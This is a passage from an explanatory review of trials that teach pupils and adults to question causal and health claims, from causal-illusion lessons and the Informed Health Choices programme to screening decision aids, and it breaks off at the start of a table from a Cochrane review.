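The researchers measured the results with a contingency learning task, a standard laboratory method for studying causal illusions. Each pupil plays a doctor who sees 40 patients one at a time, decides whether to give each a new drug, and learns whether the patient recovers. At the end, the pupil rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. With the useless drug, 75% of patients recover whether or not they take it, so the right answer is 0.

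Pupils can learn more about whether the drug works if they leave some patients untreated. A pupil who gives it to all 40 patients will see about 30 recover, but will have no untreated patients to compare them with. If the pupil treats only 20, about 15 will recover in each group, which makes it much easier to notice that the drug doesn't help.

The 2013 study randomly assigned pupils to do the task before or after the lesson, and 60 of them provided results.

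| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the useless drug | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Average rating of the working drug | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 75% | 56% |

Pupils who have just been fooled might well become sceptical of everything, and the working drug, which raises recovery from 12.5% to 75%, tests for this. Pupils who had taken the lesson rated it about as highly as those who had not yet taken it. The gap between their ratings of the two drugs was 41 points, compared with 9 points among pupils still waiting for the lesson. Fong and colleagues had used a similar safeguard, including a few problems in which the sample was large but badly biased, so it would be a mistake to criticise its size.

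However, the check is easy to pass because the working drug's effect is so obvious. Many real treatments help only a few more people in every hundred, and a lesson could make pupils too sceptical of these without affecting how they judge a drug that saves most patients. A stricter check would add a drug that raised recovery from 60% to 75%, with enough patients to make the difference noticeable.

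The task also tests only part of what the lesson teaches. The computer sets the same recovery rate for every patient who gets the same treatment, so there is no confounding for pupils to detect. They could ignore what the instructor said about unfair comparisons and still get the right answer. They can also see what happens without the drug whenever they choose, while someone reading a news story has to rely on the figures the journalist included.

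### Forty schools and a six-month follow-up

The summer camp study had few pupils, and their interest in technology may have made them unusually receptive. Martínez and colleagues therefore ran a much larger trial during normal lessons, with 1,668 pupils aged about 14 in 40 schools. They assigned whole classes at random because Covid rules prevented pupils from different classes from mixing. Before the test, the comparison classes had a workshop on astronomy and space travel that was as long as the lesson.

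The lesson again weakened the illusion without making pupils noticeably more doubtful about the working drug. Pupils who had taken the lesson gave the useless drug to 53% of their patients, compared with 66% in the other classes. Roughly a third of the lesson's effect on the ratings seems to have come from this more balanced testing. The rest suggests that pupils also paid more attention to the untreated patients they saw, although this breakdown is based partly on correlations.

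Martínez and colleagues report the effect on ratings of the useless drug as d = 0.48, but their test statistics show that this figure is a rank-biserial correlation. It compares every pupil who had the lesson with every pupil who didn't. The pupil who had the lesson rated the drug more accurately in about 74% of pairs and less accurately in 26%, with ties split equally, and the correlation is the difference between these two shares. An ordinary d would be about 0.9, a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who had the lesson judged the drug more accurately than about 82% of the comparison pupils, whereas a d of 0.48 would imply 68%.

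Six months later, 353 pupils in 10 of the schools did the task with hostile aliens in place of patients. The reported effect of d = 0.27 is again a rank-biserial correlation, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. When a pupil who had taken the lesson was compared with one who had not, the first was more accurate in about 63% of pairs. About half of the original benefit seems to have lasted, which is impressive for a single session of about 90 minutes.

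The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first test because it could not use the original comparison group. Those pupils had taken the lesson right after their test, since the researchers thought it unfair to withhold it. The follow-up instead used 96 pupils from other classes in the same schools as the comparison group. The researchers had not assigned these classes at random, and they may have differed from the others in ability or teaching.

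They had also never seen a contingency learning task. The other pupils had all done one six months earlier, so practice could explain some of those pupils' advantage. Giving both tests to an untaught group would have shown how much practice helped.

After six months, the evidence that pupils had not simply become more sceptical in general was also weaker. Pupils who had taken the lesson rated the working injection slightly lower than the comparison pupils did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the two injections only just reached statistical significance. The analysis also treated pupils as independent although they came from a small number of classes, so the results are less certain than the published figures imply. The lesson's effect probably lasted, but it could be considerably smaller or larger than the estimate.

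### Which parts of the lesson matter

The Spanish lesson informs pupils about how to judge a cause, and the ring trick motivates them to care. *Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) tested motivation and information separately in three online experiments, each with about 200 adults. Participants decided which of 30 patients should receive a useless treatment. In two of the experiments, some could earn a bonus of up to £2, on top of their £1 fee, for rating the treatment accurately. The bonus fell by two pence for every point their rating was above zero.

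The bonus made no detectable difference, whether participants heard about it before they treated any patients or just before they rated the treatment. They may have thought they were already judging correctly, in which case more effort would lead to the same mistake.

Giving people information worked better. In the third experiment, some participants read that people often misjudge causes and that they should compare recovery with and without the treatment. They gave modestly lower ratings than the others. But the instructions also changed the goal of the task from curing as many patients as possible to finding out whether the treatment worked, so either the new goal or the explanation could have produced the improvement.

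This difference in goals also exists outside the laboratory. A doctor who wants to cure people has good reason to give everyone a cheap treatment that might help. Someone with back pain may not want to skip a remedy for a week to see what happens. People can therefore understand the need for a comparison and still never make one. A more realistic aim might be to teach people to look for the results of a proper trial instead of trusting their own experience.

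Seeing more cases does not reliably correct the illusion. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people saw six blocks of records, covering 288 patients in all, some of whom had taken a drug. In each block, 27 of the 36 treated patients and 9 of the 12 untreated ones recovered, which is 75% of each group. After each block, people rated the drug and estimated how many patients out of 100 would recover with it and without it. About 59% kept the same false belief in the drug throughout, while the other 41% gradually lowered their ratings.

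Another group saw all 288 records but answered these questions only at the end. Their ratings were about as high as the first group's after one block. Being asked repeatedly about untreated patients may have helped more than seeing additional records. If so, a teacher or doctor could get some of the benefit of a lesson by asking, "How many people would have got better without it?"

Even a lesson that doesn't mention cause and effect can weaken the illusion. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, gave psychology students in Barcelona a fake personality test, then gave them all the same vague description. The students who had the lesson before the assessment rated the description's accuracy at 84 out of 100 on average. They also tried to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting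 from the example 2-4-6. Most people guess that the numbers must rise by two and test only sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12, so they never learn that any rising sequence follows the rule.

After the instructor explained both exercises, these students rated a useless drug lower than an untaught group did (d = 0.65). They also gave it to fewer patients, perhaps because they had learned to look for cases that could prove them wrong. But the study didn't include a drug that worked, so the students may have given lower ratings partly because they had just fallen for a trick and become distrustful.

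The lesson didn't change students' overall belief in the paranormal. They did become more doubtful about predicting the future, a category that included astrology, but the instructor had used horoscopes as an example. This suggests that a teacher who wants pupils to question supplements should discuss supplements in class rather than rely on a general lesson.

The lesson may not need the ring trick. Martínez and colleagues cite earlier research in which a similar lesson sometimes worked on adults without it, and they kept it for teenagers mainly because pupils enjoy it and schools value it. That is reasonable for a class that might otherwise pay little attention. Written instructions would be much cheaper for adults, although no one has shown that their effect lasts as long.

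### "Correlation cannot mean causation"

Students who learn to distrust correlations can go too far and conclude that a correlation rules out causation. In *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025) gave 124 students at a small American college an exam question about what could be concluded from a study that found a correlation between mood and social media use. Of the 123 who answered, 63% correctly said that a causal relationship was possible in either direction, 31% said that one was not possible, and only 6% claimed that the study showed a cause.

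Nearly all of these students would have seemed to understand the subject if the exam had asked only whether the study proved a cause. Yet a third of them would apparently dismiss evidence that might be important. For example, the case that smoking causes lung cancer in humans rests largely on correlations, because nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher, who smoked and advised tobacco firms, argued that this evidence was too weak.

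The 31% may be too high. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the wrong answer could have confused students, and they asked just one question. The share who chose this answer ranged from 23% to 46% across the five classes. The students didn't take a test before the course, so there is no way to tell how many of them learned the mistake there.

Stevens and colleagues suspect that the slogan "correlation does not equal causation" is partly to blame, because it is easy to misremember as "correlation means no causation". The version with "imply" is worse, because "imply" means "guarantee" in logic and "suggest" in ordinary speech. Teachers also like absurd examples, such as ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together because hot weather increases both. A student who hears only such examples could conclude that correlations are always meaningless.

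Similar confusion can affect how students judge experiments. *Writing practical pre- and post-tests for concepts in introductory courses* describes a question about a trial that randomly assigned people with colds to mindfulness meditation or relaxation exercises. The meditators recovered sooner, and the random assignment supports a causal conclusion. But in interviews, some statistics students were unwilling to infer causation under any circumstances. In health decisions, this could be as harmful as accepting causal claims too readily, since a patient who rejects them all has no reason to prefer a tested drug to an untested one.

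Stevens and colleagues suggest saying that correlation "does not guarantee causation", and using both examples in which later trials confirmed a correlation and examples in which they did not. They have no evidence yet that either change helps, and new wording alone may achieve little. In an experiment they cite by Hill and colleagues (2024), statistics students read descriptions of results in either causal or more cautious language, and the cautious language did not seem to reduce mistaken causal conclusions.

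The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who helped introduce randomised trials to medicine, asked whether any other explanation of the facts was as likely as cause and effect, or more likely. His question may be a better guide than any slogan. The algebra worksheet trains students to think of other explanations, but does much less to help them judge how likely those explanations are. A student can list three alternatives to the claim that smoking causes cancer without noticing that all three are far-fetched. Judging how likely an explanation is takes knowledge of the subject, which a short general lesson can't supply.

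## Trials of general health-claim education in schools and among adults

Informed Health Choices, a programme developed by researchers in East Africa and Norway, teaches children and adults to ask what a health claim is based on, which they can do even if they know little about medicine. The programme covers claims about any "treatment", meaning anything people do for their health, from having an operation to eating herbs or fruit. It doesn't teach Bayes' rule, but gives learners a short list of warnings, such as that a remedy many people use isn't necessarily safe, and some basic rules for comparing treatments fairly.

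### Ugandan primary schools

In 2016 the researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda either to teach the programme to children aged 10 to 12 or to carry on as usual. Teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught nine 80-minute lessons in one term. The textbook is a comic-strip story about two children, John and Julie, who learn to question claims about treatments. Each pupil also had an exercise book.

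At the end of the term, children in both groups took a test with two multiple-choice questions on each of the course's 12 ideas. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 9 of the 24 questions right, and the pass mark was 13. The first report on the trial, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017), found that 69% of children in the taught schools passed, compared with 27% in the others. The lessons helped children at every reading level, but good readers gained more.

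Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, report that when the children took the same test a year later, 80% of the taught children and 52% of the others passed. The taught children seemed to have forgotten nothing, but the gap between the groups had shrunk from 42 percentage points to 29. The published differences of 50 and 40 points are larger because the researchers converted them from odds ratios in a statistical model. Both groups may have improved because the children were a year older, read better and had seen the questions before. Nsangi and colleagues could not explain why the comparison schools improved more.

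Many children also missed the second test. In the taught schools 62% of enrolled children took it, compared with 45% in the others, perhaps because teachers who had given the lessons tried harder to arrange it. The missing children probably don't account for the whole effect. The taught children scored 17 percentage points higher on average, and the gap would still have been 6 points under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption about who was missing.

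The results for individual ideas are less impressive. After a year, 74% of the taught children got both questions right on whether new or expensive treatments are better, compared with 49% of children in the other schools. Only 32% did so on why a treatment needs a comparison, compared with 10% in the other schools, and 29% on why the groups compared must be alike, compared with 12%. The lessons helped, but about 70% of the taught children had not reliably learned these last two ideas, which are the ones a child most needs to resist a causal illusion or notice confounding.

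Nsangi and colleagues also asked about the last treatment claim the children had heard. About 54% of the taught children said they had thought about what it was based on, compared with 49% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Right after the lessons, taught children were more likely than the others to say they would find out whether a claim came from research, but a year later that difference had almost disappeared.

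### A podcast for their parents

A linked trial recruited 675 parents of children in these schools. Nearly half of the parents had no more than a primary education. A research assistant visited each parent once a week for seven to ten weeks with a portable player. Some parents heard a podcast about judging health claims, and the others heard ordinary public health announcements about the same illnesses.

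The podcast tells stories about claims its listeners might have come across, such as that quail eggs make people very strong or that cooking oil heals a burn. One episode explains that women who take contraceptive pills may gain weight without the pills being the cause. According to *Development of mass media resources to improve the ability of parents*, every episode tells listeners that the programme will help them judge claims but will leave the choice of treatment to them.

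Shortly after the last episode, 71% of the podcast group passed an 18-question test, compared with 38% of the others. A year later, Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) report in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, 47% of the podcast group and 40% of the others passed. After adjustment for education, the podcast group's advantage had fallen by more than two-thirds, from 34 points to about 10, and the true figure after a year could be anywhere from 1 to 19. The researchers put retention at 67%, but they calculated this from the podcast group's pass rates alone, which include parents who would have passed without the podcast.

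Semakula and colleagues suggest that parents needed more active practice. Their children had done exercises and classroom activities, while the parents mostly listened. The explanation is plausible, but the children also had about 12 hours of lessons and were used to studying, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of practice. The podcast might also do less well as a broadcast, because few listeners would have someone visit every week to play it.

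### Ten lessons in secondary schools

The researchers then wrote a course for secondary schools and tested it in 2022 in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. They randomly assigned 244 schools to teach the course or follow the usual curriculum. One class from each school took part, for a total of 11,344 students with an average age of about 16. Teachers had two or three days of training and taught from web pages, using a projector or a blackboard.

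Ssenyonga, Lewin and colleagues (2024), in *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, list the ten lessons. The first four cover health actions, health claims, unreliable claims and reliable claims, and the fifth is a review. The sixth and seventh are about why a fair study needs large enough, randomly created groups. The eighth and ninth apply the ideas to personal and community choices, and the tenth is another review. Each lesson was supposed to take 40 minutes, but in Uganda they averaged 69 minutes, and teachers taught most of them during time meant for private reading.

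The course teaches nine ideas. The table shows how many of the taught students answered both questions about each idea correctly a year later. About 11% would do so by guessing.

| Idea | Both questions right |
|---|---|
| Treatments can do harm as well as good | 47% |
| Large, dramatic effects are rare | 29% |
| Personal experience alone is not enough | 46% |
| New or impressive technology is not always better | 61% |
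| Widely used treatments are not always helpful or safe | 42% |
| Finding out what a treatment does requires a comparison | 38% |
| The people compared should be similar | 42% |
| Small studies can mislead | 33% |
| Benefits and savings need weighing against harms and costs | 37% |

These figures come from Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, with one correction. They report that 1,270 of 4,324 students got both questions right on the idea that dramatic effects are rare, which is 29%, but they print 21% and conclude that students forgot half of what they had learned about it. At 29%, students seem to have remembered this idea about as well as the others. The figure for personal experience is also uncertain, since the published count would make it 32%.

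The test had 18 multiple-choice questions about short situations. For instance, a question on small studies might describe a doctor who tries a medicine on ten patients and ask how sure she can be that it works. Students needed nine correct answers to pass and 14 to show what the researchers called mastery. A student who guessed every answer would get six right on average and have about an 11% chance of passing. Separate questions asked students to imagine being ill and hearing that a treatment would help, and then to say how likely they would be to find out what the claim was based on.

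| | Taught schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, end of term | 58.1% | 25.7% |
| Passed, a year later | 52.6% | 28.7% |
| Mastery, end of term | 19.7% | 1.4% |
| Mastery, a year later | 15.5% | 2.4% |

The lessons raised pass rates in all three countries, and about three quarters of the advantage remained after a year. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of the taught students in Kenya passed the later test, compared with 32% of the others. In Rwanda the figures were 51% and 20% (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*). *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention* (Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the effect in Uganda also largely lasted.

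Of the students who took part, 27% did not take the second test, many probably because they had changed schools or dropped out. In Kenya, the students who missed it had done slightly worse on the first test than those who stayed, so the later pass rates may be a little too high. But the two groups lost students at nearly the same rate, so the missing students are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

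Nearly half of the taught students still failed after a year. Students in large classes gained less, and girls probably gained less than boys. Teachers reported that students met the goals of most lessons, but not those on random allocation and on chance. The Ugandan students whom Ssenyonga and colleagues interviewed likewise gave more examples of using the ideas about claims than those about research. They found it easier to recognise that a neighbour's story was weak evidence than to explain what better evidence would be.

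### A diary of real claims

Students taking a test know that there is a claim to judge. To see how students dealt with claims outside the classroom, Chesire and colleagues gave a "diary" to about ten randomly chosen students from each school a year after the lessons. Each student had to recall a claim from the past week about the effect of something people do for their health, then say what the claim was based on, how reliable it was, and whether they would act on it.

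The researchers marked the answers in steps. They marked the third step only for students who had correctly named both a health action and its supposed effect, and the fourth only for those who had also identified the basis for the claim.

| Step | Taught students | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named the health action | 873 of 1,234 (70.8%) | 781 of 1,251 (62.4%) |
| 2. Named the claimed effect | 781 of 1,232 (63.4%) | 725 of 1,249 (58.1%) |
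| 3. Identified the basis for the claim | 462 of 754 (61.3%) | 370 of 697 (53.1%) |
| 4. Judged its reliability correctly | 285 of 463 (61.6%) | 155 of 371 (41.8%) |

The main result, in the last row, is that after adjustment the taught students were 16.1 percentage points more likely to judge the claim's reliability correctly, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 23.7 points. This is the closest to everyday life of the programme's results, because the students supplied the claims themselves.

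However, the last row no longer compares the randomized groups, because each step removed some students and the lessons affected who remained. Some taught students probably reached the fourth step only because of the course. If they were weaker than the others who reached it, the comparison understates the effect. The lessons may also have led students to choose claims that are easy to judge, such as a friend's story about a herbal tea, which would make the comparison overstate the effect.

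Counting everyone who started the diary avoids this problem. On that basis, 285 of the 1,234 taught students (23%) reached a correct judgement, compared with 155 of the 1,251 others (12%). The lessons seem to have enabled about one more student in nine to identify and correctly judge a claim from their own life. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gap in test scores.

Even this may be slightly generous, because the course begins by explaining what a "health action" and a "health claim" are, so students who took it may have better understood what to record in the diary. Nobody had checked the marking scheme against another measure, and different pairs of people marked the diaries in each country.

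The students' reasons for following or ignoring the advice differed less. Among those who reached this stage, 42% of the taught students mentioned how reliable the claim was, compared with 34% of the others, and 38% mentioned disadvantages, compared with 31%. Among those counted for personal experience, 84% of the taught students and 90% of the others gave it as a reason, even though the course teaches students not to rely on it. All three differences are in the direction the lessons were meant to produce, but chance could explain each one. With so few students left, the diary could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the lessons had no effect on decisions.

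A student who recognises that a claim is weak may still have good reason to act on it. Someone with a sore throat might try honey on a friend's advice because it is cheap and pleasant. The diary would therefore have had to record the costs and risks of each action to show which students had decided well.

### Harms of teaching people to question claims

Teachers in the secondary-school trials reported no adverse events, but a year later the researchers asked the taught students and their teachers directly about harms. About 18% of the students had found the lessons stressful, and 26% said the lessons had harmed them in some other way. Most had challenged something a teacher, parent or friend had said, and between 14% and 20% of students described the experience as bad. Half of the teachers had seen students relying on the unreliable claims that the course used as examples, apparently because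 the students remembered the claims but forgot the warnings about them.

The researchers did not ask these questions in the comparison schools, so the answers can't show how much harm the lessons caused. Many teenagers who take no course in critical thinking also find school stressful and argue with their parents. Of the students who were taught the lessons, 64% considered them more helpful than their other subjects.

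In *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) list harms that such courses might cause. They drafted the list from earlier work, revised it after 38 outside experts commented, and then interviewed three teachers, who had nothing to add. The framework has five main categories and a sixth for anything else.

| Category | Possible harm |
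|---|---|
| Decisions | Students misunderstand an idea, or apply it where it doesn't fit |
| Psychological | Students become distrustful, pessimistic or stressed |
| Equity | Students who were already ahead benefit most |
| Social | Students quarrel with family, teachers or health workers |
| Waste | The lessons take time from something more useful |

The most worrying example is a student who takes "unreliable" to mean "false". If a neighbour recommends a vaccine because her children stayed healthy, her story is poor evidence, but the vaccine may still work, and good trials may show that it does. A student who rejects the vaccine because the argument for it was bad makes much the same mistake as the psychology students who thought a correlation rules out causation.

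The choice of examples could make this worse. Oxman and colleagues acknowledge that the secondary course mostly uses examples from modern medicine to explain how research can mislead. There is less research on herbal remedies, and students who believe in them might become defensive if they were used as examples. But a student could conclude from the medical examples that doctors and scientists are especially untrustworthy.

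The framework describes how harm could happen, but hardly anyone has tried to find out how often it does. Oxman and colleagues reviewed 35 reports of studies that taught the public to think critically about health, and only one had measured a possible adverse effect. A future trial could ask both groups of schools the same questions about stress and conflict, and check whether students who had the lessons became less willing to accept treatments that work.

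### A booklet and a podcast for American adults

Patients who want to compare treatments also need to understand figures about risk. Woloshin and colleagues wrote a booklet, or primer, to teach the necessary skills. It is meant to help with any choice that involves such figures, unlike a decision aid for one screening test.

*The effectiveness of a primer to help people understand risk* (2007) reports two randomised trials of the primer. One enrolled 334 people who had attended public lectures at Dartmouth Medical School in New Hampshire. The other enrolled 221 veterans and their relatives, recruited in the waiting areas of a hospital in Vermont. The comparison groups received a general health booklet from a government agency.

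| | Primer | Other booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture audience: passed the test | 74% | 56% |
| Lecture audience: average score out of 100 | 81 | 75 |
| Veterans and relatives: passed the test | 44% | 26% |
| Veterans and relatives: average score out of 100 | 69 | 62 |

The primer raised the pass rate by 18 points in both trials, so it was useful to people with very different backgrounds. But veterans who had read it still did worse than members of the lecture audience who hadn't. In the veterans' group, 85% of those given the primer finished the study, compared with 96% of those given the other booklet. This may have slightly inflated the result if the people who gave up were those who found the primer difficult.

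The primer made people more interested in medical statistics, but it didn't increase their confidence in interpreting them any more than the other booklet did. Readers may therefore not have noticed that they had improved, and people who don't trust their ability to read a risk figure may leave the decision to their doctor. Woloshin and colleagues did not measure whether readers later made better decisions.

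Mora Ringle and Jensen-Doss also tested an American version of the Ugandan podcast, in *A Critical Health Literacy Podcast to Counter Health Misinformation at Scale*. They published the results in January 2026 but had collected the data in May 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. They recruited 250 parents through a website where people do small paid tasks, and 60% of the parents had at least a bachelor's degree. Half listened to a 32-minute podcast about claims such as elderberry curing flu in children or butter healing burns. The others listened to a guided meditation of about the same length.

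Immediately afterwards, the podcast group answered an average of 15.5 of 21 questions correctly, compared with 13.2 in the meditation group, a small-to-medium difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In the podcast group, 52% got at least 18 right, compared with 26% in the meditation group. Since the parents took no later test, and most of the Ugandan podcast's effect had gone after a year, there is little reason to expect this effect to last without reminders.

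The podcast had less effect on attitudes. One episode used the claim that vaccines cause autism to show what can go wrong when people trust a single small study, but parents who heard it were just as worried about vaccine safety as those in the meditation group. Most parents in both groups had few such worries, so there was little room for improvement. When parents divided 99 points among the things they would want from a mental health treatment, the podcast group gave scientific evidence 30 points and the meditation group gave it 26. The researchers compared the groups on about 15 measures, so one or two of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

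### Whether the tests overstate the gain

The programme's researchers wrote the lessons, developed the main test and ran the trials. Mugisha and colleagues state that they designed the secondary-school test to measure the ideas taught in the lessons. Students in the comparison schools therefore took a test based on lessons they had not received.

Some overlap between the teaching and the test is reasonable, because if the ideas are worth knowing, it is fair to check that people have learned them. Semakula and colleagues made sure that the parents' test used different examples from the podcast, so a parent who had only memorised that quail eggs don't make people strong would have gained no advantage. They also made sure that people who hadn't heard the podcast could understand the test's wording.

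But the gains may be smaller for ideas that the lessons didn't cover. The primary-school test included two questions on one such idea, that a treatment and an outcome can go together without one causing the other. A year later, 36% of the taught children answered both correctly, compared with 27% of the others. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, about half the average for the 12 ideas taught. The children may have worked out part of the answer from what they knew about fair comparisons. This is only one idea, though, and one of the taught ideas showed an equally small gain.

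The American trial had a similar pattern. Parents who heard the podcast were more likely to say they would find out whether a claim came from a "fair comparison", a phrase the podcast repeats. They were no more likely to say they would find out what a claim was based on, a broader version of the same habit. Mora Ringle and Jensen-Doss suggest that the repetition explains the difference.

Pass rates can also make a gain look larger than it is. In the secondary schools, the taught students averaged 50.7% a year later, or about nine correct answers out of 18. Students in the comparison schools averaged 38.8%, or about seven. The pass mark was nine, so two more correct answers were enough for many more students to pass. The difference in averages is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is still a good result for ten lessons.

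Most of the nine ideas are warnings, so a student might also score well by doubting everything. The Spanish researchers had checked for this with a drug that worked. In contrast, one of the measures that Nsangi and colleagues used for children's judgements of real claims rewarded doubt. If a child said that a claim came from someone's experience or an expert's opinion, the child's answer counted as consistent only if the child was not very sure of the claim. If the claim came from a study that compared treatments, both "very sure" and doubt counted as consistent.

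A test would be fairer if the people who wrote it had no part in writing the lessons. It could use real advertisements and news stories, about half of them making claims that good trials support. Participants could get credit for believing the supported claims as well as for doubting the rest.

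## Trials that measured screening decisions

Screening lets researchers see what people do with medical figures, because a laboratory or clinic records who takes the test, but attendance alone is a poor guide to how well people decided. In *A Personalised and Gamified Digital Decision Aid for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, Celebrin, Filosa and colleagues (2026) offered a smartphone app to 50-year-olds around Brescia in Italy who were receiving their first invitation to bowel cancer screening. Of the 248 people who signed up, 87% took the test, which looks for traces of blood in the stool. Yet when they joined, only 9% gave the right answer on how far screening reduces deaths, and 6% on false positives.

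These people were unusually keen, since only about 1% of those invited signed up. Many of them might have made the same choice with full information, but the attendance figure doesn't show how many. If attendance were the measure of success, someone who studied the evidence and declined would also count as a failure.

### Overdiagnosis

People who decline breast screening after reading about it often do so because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the person's life. *Overdetection in breast cancer screening* advises explaining overdiagnosis separately from false positives, because its consequences are more serious. After a false positive, further tests normally show that the woman doesn't have cancer. An overdiagnosed cancer is real, and because doctors can't tell it from a dangerous one, they usually treat it, and the woman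 may well believe afterwards that screening saved her life.

Researchers can therefore only estimate overdiagnosis, by comparing how many cancers doctors find in groups with and without screening. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* cites estimates that screening prevents one breast cancer death for every 235 women invited over 20 years, and that about 19% of the cancers found in invited women are overdiagnosed. The figures come from an independent British panel, which estimated that about 68 of every 1,000 invited women would be diagnosed with breast cancer in those 20 years. In round numbers, these estimates imply the following.

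| | 1,000 women not invited | 1,000 women invited |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that they have breast cancer | 55 | 68 |
| Die of breast cancer | 21 | 17 |

Screening prevents about 4 deaths and leads to about 13 unnecessary diagnoses. Some sources put overdiagnosis at 11% instead of 19% because they express much the same excess as a share of all the breast cancers found over the rest of the women's lives. Other estimates differ in more than the denominator. Hersch, Copp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Authors’ response* that prominent published figures are far apart, so the 13 could be considerably too high or too low.

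*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian panel that writes screening guidelines, found that more than half of women would probably accept up to six overdiagnoses to prevent one death. If so, most women who understood the table would attend. But for *Decisions to decline breast screening and/or breast cancer treatment*, Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong (2024) interviewed 20 women in Britain who had turned down screening, further tests or treatment because of overdiagnosis. According to the Canadian review, many women in the studies it covered didn't fully understand overdiagnosis even after an explanation, so some of the preferences it reports may not be well informed.

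### Scoring an informed choice

Most trials score decisions with a measure that the psychologist Theresa Marteau and her colleagues published in 2001. It combines a knowledge test, a questionnaire about the person's attitude to screening, and a record of whether they were screened. A choice counts as informed if the person passes the knowledge test and acts in line with their attitude.

*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, by Smith, Trevena and colleagues, reports a trial that used this measure. The participants were 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 who had little formal education and lived in poorer parts of New South Wales. Everyone received a stool test kit by post. Two thirds also received a decision aid, a 33-page booklet and a DVD that showed the outcomes of screening as diagrams of 1,000 ovals. The others received the government's standard booklet.

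The table shows how the participants divided. Only the first two rows count as informed choices.

| Knowledge | Attitude | Took the test | Decision aid | Standard booklet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Positive | Yes | 20% | 11% |
| Adequate | Negative | No | 13% | 1% |
| Adequate | Negative | Yes | 14% | 5% |
| Adequate | Positive | No | 8% | 2% |
| Inadequate | Positive | Yes | 15% | 41% |
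| Inadequate | Negative | No | 11% | 10% |
| Inadequate | Negative | Yes | 10% | 19% |
| Inadequate | Positive | No | 8% | 12% |

The decision aid raised the share of informed choices from 12% to 34%, entirely by increasing people's knowledge about screening. It didn't make them more likely to act in line with their attitude to screening. Among people given the decision aid, 59% did so, compared with 63% of those given the standard booklet.

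The match between attitudes and decisions is hard to interpret because the researchers counted only scores of 27 or more as positive, on a scale from 6 to 30. They chose 27 because it was the median. They would have counted a man who scored 26, understood all the figures and took the test as acting against his own attitude.

### Two bowel-screening trials with different results

Laboratory records showed that 59% of the people given the decision aid completed the test, compared with 75% of those given the standard booklet. Both groups scored about 3.5 out of 4 on basic ideas, such as the fact that screening can miss cancers. On the numbers, the decision aid group averaged 2.9 out of 8, compared with 0.6 for the booklet group. Smith and colleagues suggest that people became less keen on the test because they had learned how small their own chance of benefit was.

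However, the standard booklet said testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third", without giving the starting risk. Part of the 16-point gap may therefore be due to this relative risk persuading people in the comparison group to take the test. A third group that received only the kit would have shown how much each booklet changed the proportion of people who took the test.

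In Germany, better information made no difference to screening attendance. *Effect of evidence based risk information on "informed choice"* (Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of 1,577 members of a health insurance fund, aged 50 to 75. They were sent either a 38-page brochure with figures on benefits and harms or the official leaflet, which gave no numbers for a person's own risk or benefit. Six weeks later they answered a postal questionnaire on knowledge and attitudes, and after six months they reported whether they had gone for screening or planned to.

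| | Brochure | Official leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Good knowledge (at least 4 of 8 questions right) | 59.6% | 16.2% |
| Positive attitude to screening | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| Had screening or planned to | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Informed choice | 44.0% | 12.8% |

One question, on positive predictive value, asked how many of 1,000 people of the participant's age with a positive stool test have bowel cancer, and offered six answers from 10 to 1,000. The correct answer was chosen by 47% of the brochure group and 22% of the leaflet group, which did little better than random guessing. Another question asked how many of 1,000 people regular testing saves from dying of bowel cancer, and 39% of the brochure group and 4% of the leaflet group correctly answered one or two. Participants were at home and could have looked up the answers in the brochure, so these results may not reflect what they remembered.

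The 72% attendance figure also consists mostly of people who had only said that they intended to go. Insurance records for the six months show that 18.0% of the brochure group and 16.9% of the leaflet group had a stool test, and 3.8% and 3.4% had a screening colonoscopy. Stool tests were due every one or two years and colonoscopies every ten, so many people had no reason to go within six months. But people who favour screening will naturally also plan to have it, so counting plans as behaviour makes a match with attitudes almost automatic.

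Several things could explain why attendance fell in Australia but not in Germany. The Australians had a kit at home and had to decide whether to use it, while the Germans had to arrange a test themselves. The Australian screening programme was also still new. Only a fifth of those approached joined the German trial, and they were more likely than the others to have had a stool test in the previous three years (48% against 36%). This matters because people who already go for screening have mostly made up their minds about it.

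### Decision aids in general

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Dawn Stacey and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review of the subject, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. It reports separately several outcomes that are easily confused.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of decision aids | Certainty |
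|---|---|---|---|
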